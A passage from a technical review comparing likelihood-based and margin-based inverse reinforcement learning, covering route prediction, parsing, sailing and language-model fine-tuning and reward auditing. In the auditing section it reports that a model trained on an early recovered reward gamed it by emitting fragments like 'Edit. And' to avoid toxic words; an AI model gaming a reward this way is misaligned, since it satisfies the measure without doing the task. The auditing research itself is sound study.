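where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards consistent with the evidence and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

Suppose an adviser has seen the soft-optimal farmer only in the original region, and knows that the immediate reward for planting is between $-3$ and 0. In the dry region, the advantage of planting could be between $-0.81$ and 0.69. The expected loss could therefore be as high as 0.81 from always planting and 0.69 from always eating. Planting with probability 0.46 limits the expected loss to 0.37, whichever reward is true.

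The adviser can also use the worst-case loss to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the intended use. If a loss of 0.37 is too high, the adviser needs to observe the farmer somewhere else. Lazzati and Metelli show that when the learner has to output a reward instead of a policy, the reward with the best worst-case guarantee may lie outside the feasible set and so fail to explain the demonstrations.

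## Experiments that compare the two

The theory shows how each loss can fail, but not how much those failures hurt performance on real data. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) and Barnes and colleagues (2023) compared the losses on records of drivers' routes, and the likelihood did better both times. Neu and Szepesvári (2009) found no significant difference between the losses in training sentence parsers. Ratia and colleagues (2012) reported a large advantage for the likelihood, but they did not test a true margin-based method.

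### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the traces to a road map of the Pittsburgh area and divided them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips.

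The map was an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between them. All the learned rewards were linear in the same 22 features, which counted the miles of each type of road and the turns of each kind. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination, and the baseline predicted the fastest route.

| Model | Average overlap with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% overlap |
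|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Boltzmann action model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Margin planning beat the fastest route by 2.9 points of overlap, and maximum entropy beat it by 6.4. On the stricter measure the gains were 3.4 and 9.9 points, so maximum entropy predicted almost all of the route on about 475 more trips than margin planning did. Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy's lead over every other model was significant at the 1 per cent level. If the trips were independent, its lead over margin planning on the stricter measure would be almost eight standard errors, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because all the trips came from the same 25 drivers.

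The two rows for the action model use the same learned weights but different rules for predicting a path. Switching from the most likely path to the lowest-cost path changes the overlap by only 0.44 points. Margin planning also predicts the lowest-cost path, and with that rule the action model's overlap is 77.74 per cent, 2.45 points better than margin planning's. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the weights.

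The models learned those weights with different training procedures as well as different losses. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues trained maximum entropy on a fixed set of reasonably good paths for each trip instead of on every possible path, which Barnes and colleagues describe as re-ranking about five candidate routes. This restriction may have helped maximum entropy, since the weights did not have to rule out absurd detours. It may also have limited accuracy, because such a short list often omits the route the driver took.

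Ziebart and colleagues do not report how they chose the task loss for maximum margin planning or the strength of its penalty on the weights. However, they probably knew the method well, because one of them, Bagnell, helped develop it.

They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the recorded paths. The average log-probability was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the action model, which makes a typical path 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy. If maximum entropy assigned probability only to the restricted set of paths, part of this advantage came from having fewer alternatives. Margin planning has no score here because it does not produce probabilities.

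### The receding-horizon algorithm

Barnes and colleagues studied the same task on a much larger scale. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), includes margin planning, the Boltzmann action model and maximum entropy as special cases. It models a driver who chooses randomly, favouring better routes, for the next $H$ moves and then follows the best path to the destination. A short horizon $H$ saves computing time.

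For each recorded trip, the algorithm updates the reward as follows:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to compute $V^{(0)}(s)$, the reward of the best path from each state to the destination.
2. Apply $H$ soft updates, $V^{(h)}(s) = \log\sum_a e^{r_\theta(s,a) + V^{(h-1)}(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to.
3. Form a random policy that takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{r_\theta(s,a) + V^{(H-1)}(s')}$.
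4. From every state on the recorded trip, follow the random policy for $H$ moves and then the best path, counting the expected visits to each road.
5. Count the visits again, but make the driver's recorded move first and take one random move fewer.
6. Raise the reward of roads with more visits in step 5 than in step 4, and lower the reward of roads with fewer.

With $H = 1$, the next move is random and everything after it is optimal, which is the Boltzmann action model. With an unlimited horizon, the driver accounts for the randomness of later moves when choosing each move, as in maximum entropy. With $H = 0$, the driver never chooses randomly, so the algorithm skips steps 2 and 3. Most of the visits in steps 4 and 5 then cancel, leaving the difference between the recorded trip and the best path from its start. This is the margin planning update if the reward already includes the margin.

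The horizon changes the predictions for the driver whose routes 1 and 2 share their first road. With weights of $(0.2, 0.5)$ and no margin, the predicted probability that the driver takes the shared road is 100 per cent for $H = 0$, 77 per cent for $H = 1$ and 85 per cent for $H = 2$. A horizon longer than 2 makes no difference, because the driver makes at most two decisions.

A finite horizon also avoids a numerical problem with maximum entropy on road maps. A driver can go round the block any number of times, so the partition function sums over infinitely many paths. Longer paths have smaller weights, but if the number of paths grows faster with length than their weights shrink, the sum is infinite, and so is the loss.

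Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the maximum entropy loss when the rewards came close to zero. They controlled the spikes by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. They also started maximum entropy's soft updates from the best-path values in step 1, which made training 16 per cent faster without reducing accuracy.

### Routes in Google Maps

The full road graph had 200 million states, and the data contained 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. Training on the whole world took a lot of computation, so Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando, with 360,000 validation trips. A prediction counted as accurate only if it matched the driver's entire route. Every method predicted the route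 with the highest reward.

Barnes and colleagues combined each method with four classes of reward. For the worldwide map, the linear reward has 3,900 parameters and the neural network has 144,000. The sparse linear reward has 360 million parameters, one for each link in the road graph, and a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. The fourth class is the sum of the neural network and the sparse linear reward. The table gives the accuracy for driving.

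| Reward class | Margin planning | Boltzmann action model | Maximum entropy | RHIP, tuned horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.44% | 45.24% | 45.21% | 45.52% |
| Neural network | 42.41% | 46.17% | 45.44% | 46.26% |
| Sparse linear | 48.53% | 49.00% | 49.22% | 49.26% |
| Neural network plus sparse linear | 46.82% | 49.88% | 50.07% | 50.30% |

Maximum entropy predicted driving more accurately than margin planning with all four rewards. It led by 2.8 points with the linear reward, 3.0 with the neural network, 0.7 with the sparse linear reward and 3.3 with the combination. It also led in all four comparisons for mopeds and other two-wheelers, by 1.7 to 2.7 points. With 360,000 trips, a difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so even the smallest gap in driving accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

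The differences among the likelihood-based methods are much less certain. With the combined reward, RHIP beat the next-best method by 0.23 points for driving (p = 0.051) and by 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both results significant because they set their threshold at 0.122, but neither would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

They consider these p-values conservative because all the methods predicted the same trips. However, they chose RHIP's horizon from several candidates, and the p-values do not account for that choice. RHIP did not significantly improve the overlap between predicted and actual routes. The 2023 preprint and the 2024 ICLR version give the same accuracies and use the same threshold.

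### How much of the gap comes from the loss?

The reward class affected accuracy more than the loss did. Replacing the linear reward with the combined one raised the accuracy of maximum entropy by 4.9 points, and replacing the linear reward with the sparse linear one raised that of margin planning by 6.1 points. Margin planning with the sparse linear reward was more accurate than any of the likelihood-based methods with a linear or neural network reward.

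The paper's main reported improvements of 16 to 24 per cent are RHIP's gains over a route finder that used predicted travel times and hand-tuned penalties, not over a margin-based method. In the nine areas, the hand-tuned route finder matched 42.74 per cent of drives. Margin planning with the sparse linear reward raised this by 5.8 percentage points, about three quarters of the improvement RHIP achieved with its best reward.

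A separate parameter for each link lets the learner correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closed, so the route finder sent drivers on a long detour along narrow roads. Training gave the gated link a large bonus in the sparse reward, which restored the route drivers preferred.

For driving, the gap between maximum entropy and margin planning fell from 2.8 points with the linear reward to 0.7 with the sparse one, possibly because correcting the map removed some of the drivers' apparent inconsistency. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the gap widened again when Barnes and colleagues added the neural network, and for two-wheelers it fell only from 2.3 points to 1.7.

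**Training problems.** The linear and neural network rewards started from small random variations of the hand-tuned costs, which gave an accuracy of 42.74 per cent. With the linear reward, margin training lowered accuracy to 42.44 per cent and overlap with the actual routes from 68.2 to 65.3 per cent. Adding a neural network to the sparse linear reward made the model more flexible but lowered the accuracy of margin planning from 48.5 to 46.8 per cent.

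These results suggest that margin training had trouble finding good rewards, even when the reward class could express them. In the 2023 preprint, Barnes and colleagues describe margin planning as fast but inaccurate and unstable to train, and say that noise is the likely cause. The published version omits this description. The experiments did not vary the amount of noise, so they could not test whether it was the cause.

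The hinge loss itself may also have pulled the weights away from a good starting point, as it does for the driver with no majority route. Even the best model matched only half of the drives, so many journeys may have had no majority route.

Barnes and colleagues tuned each method a similar amount. They tried temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 for maximum entropy and the action model, horizons of 2, 10 and 100 for RHIP, and margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for margin planning. The largest margin was only three times the smallest, so a value outside this range might have worked better. Changing the margin may only rescale the solution in a linear model that starts from zero, but it could matter more here because training started from costs with a fixed scale.

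Margin planning also used a fixed bias slightly larger than the margin, presumably to keep every road's cost positive after adding the margin. If the bias acted as an extra cost on every link, it would have favoured routes with fewer links, a preference the other methods did not have.

Most of the likelihood-based methods' improvement over margin planning came from allowing one random choice at a time, as the action model does. The action model's accuracy was higher than margin planning's by 2.8 points with the linear reward and 3.1 points with the combined reward. Summing over whole paths, as maximum entropy does, removes label bias but added little. Compared with the action model, maximum entropy's accuracy was 0.03 points lower with the linear reward and 0.2 points higher with the combined reward. Summing over whole paths mattered more in Pittsburgh, where maximum entropy had 1.05 points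 more overlap than the lowest-cost path under the action model's weights.

Barnes and colleagues compared horizons and found that a horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy, with training 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. They suggest that drivers may consider all nearby paths but only approximate what comes later. Accuracy was only slightly better than with maximum entropy, so faster training is the stronger argument for the algorithm.

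### Training sentence parsers

The parsing experiments tested the losses on data without the variation found in drivers' routes. Neu and Szepesvári used sentences of up to 15 words from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which people have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence with a single parse tree. That tree served as the demonstration. The learner had to find weights for 3,392 grammar rules so that the highest-scoring tree for a new sentence would match the annotation.

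The main measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of annotated phrases that the parser finds. The baseline scored each grammar rule based on its frequency in the training data and reached an F1 of 84.47. Neu and Szepesvári call this baseline "maximum likelihood", but the likelihood-based IRL method in their experiments is a different one, maximum entropy.

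The ranking on the standard test set depended on how the step size changed with $k$, the number of passes through the training data.

| Step size | Maximum entropy | Maximum margin | Policy matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $1/k$ | 87.20 | 86.30 | 86.82 |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ | 87.26 | 87.86 | 88.03 |
| Constant | 87.27 | 88.03 | 87.96 |
| Adaptive (iRprop) | 86.82 | 87.04 | 87.66 |

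Maximum entropy scored 0.90 points higher than the margin method with one rule and 0.76 points lower with another. Its scores ranged from 86.82 to 87.27, varying less with the rule than the margin method's did.

Which method did better also depended on the measure. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, the margin method had the higher F1, but maximum entropy reproduced a larger share of whole trees exactly, 54.2 per cent compared with 52.1. The amount of training data did not clearly favour either method. The margin method had the higher F1 with the smallest and largest training sets, and maximum entropy had the higher F1 with two of the sizes in between.

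Neu and Szepesvári then repeated the comparison with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Without regularisation, the average F1 was 88.45 for the margin method, 88.28 for maximum entropy and 88.26 for policy matching. With regularisation, the averages were 87.91, 88.16 and 88.46, respectively. None of the differences among these three methods was significant. Neu and Szepesvári warn that relying on one test set can lead to false conclusions; on the single test set they used earlier, regularised policy matching had seemed to beat maximum entropy by 0.9 points.

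All three methods did significantly better than the perceptron and MWAL. Without regularisation, the perceptron and the margin method differ only in the task loss, so comparing them isolates the margin's contribution. Adding the task loss raised the average F1 from 87.86 to 88.45 and the share of exactly correct trees from 49.7 to 52.1 per cent.

The approximation used for maximum entropy complicates the comparison. A long sentence can have an enormous number of possible parse trees, so Neu and Szepesvári replaced the sum over all trees with a sum over the 50 best. Training for 100 passes took about 13 hours with this approximation, compared with 8 for the margin method. They also chose the size of the margin from preliminary experiments and used a deliberately simple grammar.

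The margin method may have done as well as maximum entropy here, but not on routes, because the training data contain one preferred tree for each sentence, whereas different drivers might choose different routes. It may also have helped that the parser had thousands of weights to separate that tree from the alternatives, while the Pittsburgh models had only 22. Neu and Szepesvári did not test either explanation.

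### Grid worlds and sailing

Ratia and colleagues compared maximum likelihood under the Boltzmann action model with policy matching and MWAL. Neither alternative is strictly a margin-based method, so the results cannot show whether maximum likelihood is better than maximum margin planning.

In one grid world, the agent had to follow a narrow passage to a corner without falling into a pit. The expert's value was 0.996, and all three methods reached more than 0.95, with maximum likelihood highest at 0.987. In another grid, where the agent had to follow paths to a goal, the methods came close to the expert's value of 0.936. Most of the differences arose when policy matching or MWAL converged to a poor solution that left the agent in a pit or slow to escape from one.

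The sailing problem produced much larger differences. The learner had to infer the penalties for sailing in each direction relative to the wind, and for changing tack, from 5,120 expert trajectories. The true weights were between −1 and −4, except the weight for sailing directly into the wind, which was −100,000. The table shows results averaged over ten runs for three ways of computing the derivatives.

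| Derivatives | Method | Value under the true reward | States with the expert's action | Time for 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated until convergence | Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 93.9% | 332 s |
| | Policy matching | −1,630 | 90.9% | 376 s |
| | MWAL | −15,440 | 83.9% | 523 s |
| Matrix inversion | Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 93.9% | 53 s |
| | Policy matching | −2,035 | 91.1% | 48 s |
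| | MWAL | −395 | 85.4% | 48 s |
| Single step | Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 94.5% | 35 s |
| | Policy matching | −416 | 93.9% | 37 s |
| | MWAL | −16,814 | 86.3% | 35 s |

Maximum likelihood matched the expert's value of −11.76 in every case. The other methods look far worse mainly because of the large penalty for sailing into the wind. With single-step derivatives, policy matching chose the expert's action in 93.9 per cent of states, the same share as maximum likelihood with matrix inversion, yet its value was −416. If the penalty is 100,000 per move into the wind, one such move in about 250 trips would explain the difference.

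Ratia and colleagues confirm that a few wrong actions caused most of the losses. Avoiding those actions is an advantage for maximum likelihood, since one mistake can outweigh many correct choices. But the size of the gap depends on the penalty the problem's designer chose. A weight of −1,000 for the same mistakes would make policy matching's loss about a hundred times smaller.

The results for MWAL also raise doubts about whether the algorithm had converged. Its value improved from −15,440 to −395 when Ratia and colleagues computed the feature expectations by matrix inversion. Both calculations should give the same answer for a fixed policy, so the loss alone does not explain the change. Ratia and colleagues say this result needs further investigation.

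Estimating the derivatives with a single step cut the time for maximum likelihood from 332 to 35 seconds. Policy matching sped up by a similar factor, so the savings came from the derivatives rather than the likelihood. The approximation did not reduce the value that maximum likelihood achieved in this problem, but MWAL failed to find a sensible policy in either grid world when it used single-step estimates.

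### Work from 2025 and 2026

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that directly compare the two losses are hard to find. Recent papers often start from maximum entropy. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maximum entropy rather than margin-based methods because maximum entropy models a full distribution over trajectories, so it can allow for suboptimal experts. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses maximum entropy as its baseline.

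Gammelli and colleagues view margins more favourably in their 2026 textbook, calling them highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives. The parsing results are compatible with this view, but a direct test would have to vary the expert's consistency while holding the reward class and the amount of tuning fixed.

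## Both approaches applied to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing is a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Because the transition is deterministic, maximum likelihood and min-max IRL choose the same reward from a given class, even on a finite dataset.

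With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. No learner can sum over them all or reliably find the best one, so both approaches work with sampled responses. Researchers have used likelihood-based methods mainly to train models on example responses, and margin-based methods mainly to audit finished models, which means reconstructing the reward they were trained on.

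### When reward learning reduces to fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to train a model on example responses, is behaviour cloning applied to text. It raises the probability of each token in the examples. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that cloning a policy $p$ is the same as min-max IRL with rewards of the form $\beta\log p(a \mid s)$. If the reward class consists of these rewards for every policy the network can represent, reward learning gives the same model as SFT. The learned reward is then the model's own log-probability times a constant, so it adds no information.

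A separate reward model can change the result if it restricts the possible rewards. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, treat a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. Their modelled policy maximises reward minus $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}.$$

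Each gradient ascent step on the likelihood raises the reward of a demonstrated response and lowers the reward of a sampled one, as in maximum entropy IRL.

Suppose there are three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT eventually gives the third response a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, the reward-based policy gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 58 per cent for $R = \beta$ and 98.7 per cent for $R = 5\beta$. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over SFT, since the model keeps some of what it learned earlier. The advantage depends on the bound, because without it the reward of the third response would grow indefinitely, like the weights of the driver who always takes route 1, and the policy would approach the SFT solution.

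### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Li and colleagues, who include several of the developers of ML-IRL, propose two algorithms. One of them, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), trains an explicit reward model and then uses it to train the language model. They tested RFT with a reward model of 1 billion parameters and a language model of 1.4 billion, using 10,000 responses from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness as demonstrations. RFT produced responses with higher average scores than SFT. However, these scores are not an independent measure of quality, because the model that assigned them had also selected the demonstrations.

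The dataset also contains a rejected response to each prompt, which Li and colleagues left out of training. On test prompts, SFT gave the rejected responses higher probability than the preferred ones, while both of their algorithms did the opposite.

The other algorithm, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), needs no separate reward model. It uses $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, so each update raises the log-probability of a demonstration and lowers that of a sampled response. If the sample comes from the current model, the effect of lowering its log-probability averages to zero, because the model's probabilities always sum to 1. The exact likelihood gradient therefore equals the SFT gradient. IRFT differs from SFT because it reuses samples from earlier versions of the model and passes the difference between the two rewards through a logistic loss. Any improvement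 over SFT comes from these changes, not from maximum likelihood.

The closest competitor is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model to distinguish demonstrations from its own earlier outputs. Li and colleagues show that SPIN is a special case of IRFT with infrequent sampling. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks after training on 50,000 dialogues.

| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
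|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 37.27 | not reported |
| SPIN, better of two rounds | 37.35 | 61.02 |
| IRFT, best of four settings | 37.69 | 61.03 |

With IRFT, the larger model scored 1.55 points above its starting score, but only 0.01 above SPIN. The smaller model scored 0.34 points above SPIN. These results support contrasting demonstrations with generated text, but they give little reason to prefer IRFT to SPIN.

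In *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, Zeng (2025) adapts ML-IRL to language models for summarisation and dialogue. Zeng evaluates both the reward models and the trained language models, and also tests training that combines demonstrations with pairwise comparisons of responses.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from SFT and add one term to its loss:

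$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\,v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $v(s)$ is the soft value of the state, computed from the network's scores for the possible next tokens. Adding a constant to all these scores leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so SFT does not determine $v$. The squared quantity is the reward implied by the model, apart from scale. The added term therefore favours small rewards on the demonstrated text. Belomestny and colleagues use the same criterion to pick a reward after cloning the policy, but here it also changes the policy.

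If the model can set the scores for the driver's three routes freely and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty changes the predicted shares from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 56, 32 and 12, making the choices more varied. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary SFT.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a PaLM 2 model, on tasks including mathematics, summarisation and translation. T5's task performance improved slightly, and the diversity of its generated text improved more. PaLM 2 improved on all three tasks they tried, mainly at low sampling temperatures. The method can learn from a fixed dataset without generating text. An update of the largest T5 model took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for SFT.

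The implied rewards also contained information that SFT did not provide. After training that included some generated text, the rank correlation between a response's reward and its task score was 0.64 on one measure of summary quality, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. With $\lambda = 0$, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the correlation was weaker for mathematics because the mathematics score depends only on the final answer.

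### Reconstructing a training reward with a margin

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to score highly on it. An auditor may have access to the finished language model but not to the reward model.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether a margin-based method could reconstruct the reward. They trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then paired a response from each trained model with one from the same model before RLHF. The learner fits a linear reward to the model's internal representation of the text. If $x$ is the trained response's reward minus the earlier response's reward, the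 loss is

$$\ell(x) = \max(-x,\ -2x).$$

The loss falls by the size of the gap when the trained response is ahead and rises by twice that amount when it is behind.

This approach uses the margin idea more loosely than maximum margin planning, which compares the demonstration with the best available alternative. Here the alternative is a single response from the earlier model. The loss also has no threshold above which the demonstration's lead is large enough, although the main experiments set a minimum margin of 5 or 10.

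Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84.15 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one. The results in their appendix imply lower accuracy. On a balanced test set, the smaller model's reward recognised 50 per cent of toxic and 99.2 per cent of non-toxic sentences, or about 75 per cent overall. The corresponding figure for the larger model is about 85 per cent.

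Accuracy on toxicity labels also does not measure how well the method recovered the training reward. The larger model's recovered reward gave the same classification as the true reward on only 72 per cent of test sentences. On 14.6 per cent of sentences, the recovered reward was right and the true one was wrong. These corrections would help a developer building a toxicity filter, but they would hide the original reward's errors from an auditor who needs to find them.

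As a further check, Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the original models with the recovered rewards. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 with the recovered reward and 6.7 with the true one. The larger model's fell from 23.7 per cent to 22.3 with the recovered reward and 22.2 with the true one. Since even the true reward barely reduced the larger model's toxicity, that model's result is weak evidence that the recovered reward was accurate.

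The method also depends on RLHF having changed the model's behaviour. When Joselowitz and colleagues used a badly trained version of the smaller model, whose outputs had hardly changed, the recovered reward classified every sentence as non-toxic.

### Comparing the losses on the same pairs

A likelihood-based auditor can use the same pairs of responses. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the response after RLHF and the response before it, the two losses are

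$$\text{margin: } \max(0,\ M - \Delta), \qquad \text{likelihood: } \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau}\big),$$

where $M$ is the required margin and $\tau$ the temperature. The likelihood loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another rises with the reward gap.

Suppose a model originally gives polite, curt and insulting responses equally often. RLHF then rewards them 2.5, 0.5 and 0, with a penalty of weight $\beta = 1$ for moving away from the original model. If training reaches its optimum, the model gives these responses 82, 11 and 7 per cent of the time. With unlimited pairs and a temperature of 1, the likelihood loss recovers the reward gaps of 2 and 0.5 exactly. The margin loss with $M = 1$ gives rewards of 1, 0 and 0, so curt and insulting responses tie. An auditor using the margin loss would learn that training favoured polite responses,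 but not that it favoured curt responses over insulting ones.

The recovery is exact because the maximum-likelihood reward for each response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after RLHF to its probability before. An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could calculate this ratio directly. Fitting a reward is more useful when only the outputs are available, or when the auditor wants a simple summary of what changed. Comparing the two models cannot reveal an objective that did not change behaviour. If real training stopped short of the optimum, the gaps between the recovered rewards will also differ from those between the true rewards.

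*Learning from Failures* (October 2025) tests both the maximum-likelihood and margin-based losses on 20,000 pairs from detoxified models with 135 million to 410 million parameters. It also introduces failure-aware IRL, which gives extra weight to failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second reward component learns only from failures and is added to the main one. For these pairs, the margin-based version requires a larger margin, and the likelihood version uses a lower temperature. The learner can identify failures from small reward gaps or from toxicity labels.

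The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. AUC is the probability that the reward ranks a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. STARC measures distance from the true reward, ignoring differences in scale and offset. A perfect match scores 0, and two unrelated, normally distributed rewards would score about 1.4.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
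| Margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Likelihood | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Likelihood, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin, failures from small gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Likelihood, failures from small gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Of the two standard losses, the likelihood has the higher F1 and the margin does better on the other two measures, so neither is clearly better. With failure-aware training, the likelihood does better on all three measures, however the learner identifies failures.

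Using small gaps to identify failures gives the best F1 but also the largest distances from the true reward, although the paper claims this version has the smallest. The supporting theorem shows that stricter constraints leave fewer possible rewards, but the true reward may be among those excluded. If two responses have nearly equal true rewards, requiring a large gap between them makes the estimate less accurate. Many of the pairs may be like this, because RLHF often replaces one harmless response with another.

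The recovered rewards were still useful for training. A failure-aware reward reduced the toxicity rate of a 360-million-parameter model to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent for the true reward.

### A distribution over possible rewards

A probability model also lets an auditor measure how uncertain the recovered reward is. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) combines the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a Gaussian prior on the weights of a linear reward. It approximates the posterior with independent Gaussians, one per weight, and updates it over five rounds of data. It also cites a 2025 paper by Cai and others that treats language model alignment as Bayesian IRL but focuses more on efficient computation than on auditing.

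In the toxicity test, the average reward ranked the RLHF response above the original in 75 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. On a helpfulness task, both figures were about 73 per cent. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points.

Bou and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to train the smaller model. With the reward from the first round of data, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. An auditor checking only classification accuracy could have missed the problem, because a single-round reward ranked pairs as accurately as the five-round one.

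They attribute the improvement to a narrower posterior. By their measure of its volume, the average variance per weight was about 29 per cent lower after five rounds than after one. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches. If both versions used the same pairs, the narrowing came from the approximation rather than additional evidence.

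The uncertainty estimates helped detect unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. The average reward achieved an AUC of at most 0.71, and an ordinary toxicity classifier was close to chance. The variance also correlated strongly with distance from the training data (0.989), but much of that correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a linear reward grows with the squared size of the text's features. High variance therefore indicates unfamiliar text, but the reward can still be wrong when the variance is low.

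### How far the recovered rewards have been tested

In all three auditing studies, the researchers trained the models themselves with a known reward, so they could measure errors directly. None of the studies recovered an unknown objective or one that combined several aims. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and most tests concerned toxicity. The same group at Imperial College London produced all three studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

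Training a new model on the recovered reward is a stricter test than classification, and it exposed the fault in the first-round reward. But it cannot show that the recovered reward is the true one, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour on the prompts tested. An auditor who wants to predict behaviour on other kinds of prompts would need to test the reward on those too, including some where the candidate rewards differ.
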